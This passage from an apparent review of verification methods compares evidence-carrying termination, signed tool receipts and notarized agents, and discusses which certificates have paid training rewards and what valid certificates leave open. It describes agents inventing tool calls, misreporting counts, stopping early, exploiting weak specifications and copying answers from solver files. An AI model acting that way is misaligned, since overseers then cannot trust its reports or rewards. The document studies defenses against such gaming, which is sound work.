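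Xin and colleagues consider such attacks rare in typical AI-generated proofs. That may well be true of ordinary use, but training would reinforce any attack that succeeded. A developer could use the fast checker for every rollout and run a strict one on a random sample.

### Evidence-carrying termination

Most office tasks involve looking things up and calculating a few figures rather than proving a theorem. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) applies the idea of a certificate to an agent's claim that it has finished such a task. Under evidence-carrying termination, the agent may stop with the status COMPLETE only if a program can rebuild every required part of its answer from recorded tool results.

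The method uses three documents.

- The **contract** lists the answers required, called slots. For each slot it fixes the permitted calculation, the people or things and dates covered, the number of receipts and the tolerance for rounding. The agent can't write or change it.
- The **ledger** holds a receipt for each tool call. A receipt identifies the task, the call and the tool, contains fingerprints of the request and the response, and records whether the call succeeded and what it covered. Trusted software called the adapter writes these entries.
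- The **certificate** comes from the agent. It contains fingerprints of the task description and the ledger, which tie it to one task and one record, and a list of claims.

Every claim has the form

(slot, value, evidence, transform)

The evidence is a list of receipts, and the transform is the calculation that turns them into the value. The agent must choose the transform from a fixed list that includes sums, differences, ratios, sorting and picking the largest items, and it can't supply its own code.

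Suppose the shop's owner wants to know the total spending on stock over the 30 days. The contract asks for one slot, "total spending", calculated as a sum of exactly three receipts from this shop between days 1 and 30, with no tolerance. The ledger contains four attempted orders:

| Receipt | Day | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 140 | Accepted |
| B | 16 | 210 | Accepted |
| C | 20 | 60 | Rejected, truck full |
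| D | 24 | 90 | Accepted |

The agent submits the claim (total spending, 440, [A, B, D], sum). The checker then runs the following steps and does not let the agent stop if any of them fails.

1. **Binding.** The fingerprints match the contract's task and the current ledger.
2. **Coverage.** The certificate fills the "total spending" slot and adds no forbidden ones.
3. **Evidence.** Receipts A, B and D exist, and all three orders succeeded.
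4. **Scope.** There are three receipts, all from the right shop and the right month.
5. **Transform.** The contract permits a sum.
6. **Replay.** The checker adds 140 + 210 + 90 and gets 440, the value claimed.

A claim of 410 based on A, B and C would fail at step 3, because the supplier rejected order C. A claim of 350 based on A and B alone would fail at step 4. If the agent cited the right receipts but reported 340, the replay would expose the error.

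If the contract did not specify the number of receipts, the agent could leave out order D, report 350 and pass every other check. The contract's author can require three receipts for a month that has already ended, but nobody knows on day 1 how many a future month will need. For a future month, the contract could instead require one receipt from a tool that lists every order.

### How well the termination checks worked

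Liu first tested the method on 36 invented tasks, like looking up a value or comparing two periods. Each task had one correct version and eight with a deliberate fault, such as a missing answer, an altered figure or a receipt for the wrong item. Liu compared the method mainly with a critic, an existing program that decides whether an agent may stop, and also with a language model that read the whole record.

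In a second experiment, Liu let agents continue working after a refusal. Agents attempted each of 24 new tasks three times from a finished state and three times from an unfinished one. Liu also tested the critic inside its usual controller, which can attempt a recovery. The last two columns of the table cover 22 of the tasks, because Liu used the other two to challenge the method's trust assumptions and reported those results separately.

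| Who decides when to stop | Faulty cases accepted, of 288 | Correct cases refused, of 36 | Unfinished runs stopped too early, of 66 | Runs completed with support, of 132 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 252 | 0 | 47 | 84 |
| Critic with its controller | Not tested | Not tested | 40 | 92 |
| Language model reading the record | 56 | 18 | 18 | 64 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 0 | 0 | 97 |

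The result in the first column is less impressive than it looks because the critic is a very weak baseline, accepting seven of the eight kinds of fault in every task. The published 95% interval for the difference has zero width because each program behaved the same way on all 36 tasks. Liu also acknowledges that the faults were chosen to match the method's own checks, which gives the method an advantage.

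The second experiment is more informative because it included three kinds of fault absent from the first. On these faults, the method stopped too early in none of 18 runs, while the controller did so in 6. The language model that read the record made fewer early stops than the critic, but it often kept agents working after they had finished, and it completed the fewest runs.

However, refusing to stop does not ensure that the task gets finished. If all 66 runs that began in a finished state are among the 97 completions, the method completed only 31 of the 66 runs that began unfinished. It also used 0.9 more decision turns and about 4,650 more tokens per run than the controller, at an estimated extra cost of a quarter of a cent.

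Liu also removed the checks one at a time. Removing the coverage check let through all 36 certificates with a missing answer, and removing the replay let through all 36 with an altered value. Removing the scope check let through 12 of 36 mismatches. Removing the check on failed tool calls made no difference, because other checks caught the same faults. None of the faults tested whether the agent had used a forbidden transform.

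These results concern known faults in invented data, and nobody has reported reproducing them independently. Liu stored the outcomes but not the text of the agents' proposals, so other researchers can recalculate the totals but can't rerun the checker on the certificates.

### Who vouches for the receipts

Liu's fingerprints show whether someone changed a receipt after the certificate was made, but they don't show who wrote the receipt. A dishonest adapter could invent all three of the shop's orders, and the sum would still replay correctly. A signature from someone other than the agent can help, but how much depends on who holds the signing key.

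In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) has the agent's runtime, the program that carries out the model's tool calls, sign a receipt for each call. The signature is an HMAC, a fingerprint that depends on a secret key. The model never sees the key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call that didn't happen. A checker compares the model's reply with the receipts and flags claims that don't match, such as a report of five emails when the receipt records three.

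Basu tested the checker on 1,200 replies with planted falsehoods and 600 clean ones, in four languages. It caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing, 89.1% of wrong facts and 87.6% of wrong counts. It did less well with inferences presented as facts (82.3%) and invented sources (78.4%). It wrongly flagged 4% of clean replies. Checking added about 12 milliseconds per reply.

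The reported overall detection rate is 91%, which matches the average of the rates by language. But the rates for the six kinds of falsehood average 87%, and each kind was equally common, so the overall rate should also be 87%. Signatures also can't explain why some invented calls went undetected. The checker relies partly on the model to label its own claims, and models did so only 85% to 92% of the time.

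The printed signature formula also has a gap, because it covers the tool's name, the time, and fingerprints of the input and output, but not the count or the facts that the checker compares with the reply. Someone who could edit the stored receipts could change a count from 3 to 5 without invalidating the signature. Comparing the receipt with the original output would reveal the change.

The runtime's signature protects against a model that invents results, but not against the company that runs the agent, which controls the runtime and its key. An HMAC also uses the same key for signing and checking, so an outside auditor who could check the receipts could also forge them.

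*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) moves the signing key to the service that receives the agent's call. In the shop, the supplier would sign a receipt for the order of 140. Only the service can produce this signature, which anyone can check with the service's public key. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then adds it to a public log that independent witnesses countersign. Figuera assumes an attacker who controls both the agent and the company running it, but not the services' signing keys or the owner's decryption key.

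| | Runtime signs | Receiving service signs |
|---|---|---|
| Main protection | The model can't invent a tool call | The agent's operator can't invent one either |
| Remaining risks | A dishonest operator, a stolen key, or a tool that returns false data | A dishonest service, a stolen key, or actions that involve no participating service |
| What the author measured | Detection of planted falsehoods | Size and computing time |

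Each of Figuera's receipts is 467 bytes. On a laptop, a service took about 0.45 milliseconds to make one and an owner took about 0.28 milliseconds to check it. These times exclude the network delay of sending receipts to a public log. Figuera did not test how often the receipts expose false reports in practice, and states that no services have adopted the system.

A public log also can't guarantee a complete list of receipts, since its operator could return ten genuine ones and withhold another ten. Figuera suggests sending receipts to several independent logs, downloading a whole log, or having the log sign a statement that its list is complete, but the current version includes none of these measures.

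In a training environment, the supplier is usually a program on the developer's own server. The developer then holds both keys, so a second signature from the supplier would add no protection against the developer.

### Which certificates have paid training rewards

Among these systems, proof checkers have the clearest record of use in training. Xin and colleagues describe reinforcement learning on formal proofs as a central method for training Lean models, including AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover. They list such training among their service's main uses. Tan's models were also rewarded for verified programs, and they learned to exploit weak specifications. Adamczewski and Bloom used proof checking only to evaluate finished models.

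LEDA's checkers protect users of ordinary software. Liu, Basu and Figuera designed their systems to check agents as they work, and none of the three reports using its system to assign training rewards. Their published tests also took place outside real deployments and used invented tasks, planted falsehoods or timing measurements.

An agent that orders too much stock can still certify its spending perfectly, so using evidence-carrying termination alone as a reward would teach the agent to keep accurate accounts but not to run the shop well. It would make more sense to calculate the reward from the profit and give it only if the certificate passes. Training would also test the checks much harder than Liu's planted faults did.

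### What a valid certificate leaves open

A certificate can be valid even if its requirements don't express what was intended. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers never goes below zero, so 100 − 140 equals 0. If the shop's author uses this subtraction to define profit, an agent can prove that the shop never makes a loss, whatever it buys. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes automatic checks for this problem, division by zero, and contradictory assumptions.

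Other faults come from how a theorem is set up. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), a project to translate a long proof into Lean, searches for theorems whose assumptions resemble their conclusions. For example, if a theorem assumes that no plan makes more than 9, it is trivial to prove that no plan makes more than 9. Automatic searches can find suspicious patterns like this, but they can't show whether the owner also cares about customers who leave empty-handed.

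People therefore have to review the requirements. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom, a mathematician who curates a website of Erdős problems, checked each statement that a model had translated into Lean. Adamczewski did not repeat this review for the number-sequence conjectures, and thinks some of them probably differ from what their authors meant. A mistranslated conjecture is often easier to settle, so a model's score may include some of these by accident.

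*ProofPatch* (2026) helps reviewers by changing a statement and running its proof again. If the proof still works, it never used the part that changed. In the lamp example, a reviewer could remove the limit of two cases of lamps. The true maximum then rises from 10 to 12, so if the proof of 10 still passed, it would mean the limit was hidden elsewhere in the definitions. ProofPatch also compares fingerprints to ensure that Lean checked the statement the reviewer saw.

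The evidence can also be wrong at its source. In Basu's test, 1.3% of the claims in the most trusted category were false, mostly because the tool had returned bad data. If the shop's ordering tool records prices without tax, the spending report will be too low even though every receipt is genuine. Liu's guarantee holds only if the contract states the real requirements and the adapter records the evidence faithfully.

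Finally, a certificate about a result doesn't necessarily show how the agent got it. The dual values prove that the plan (2, 2) is the best even if the agent copied both the plan and the values from the solver's files. This matters in training, because rewarding the agent would teach it to look for those files. It may not matter to a shopkeeper who only needs a good plan, or to a mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true.

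A contract can include a rule about how the agent does the task, such as "the agent never opened the solver's files". Receipts for three orders can't show that the agent followed this rule. Without a complete, independent record of the files the agent opened, the certificate can still prove that the plan is optimal, but it can't establish whether the agent cheated.
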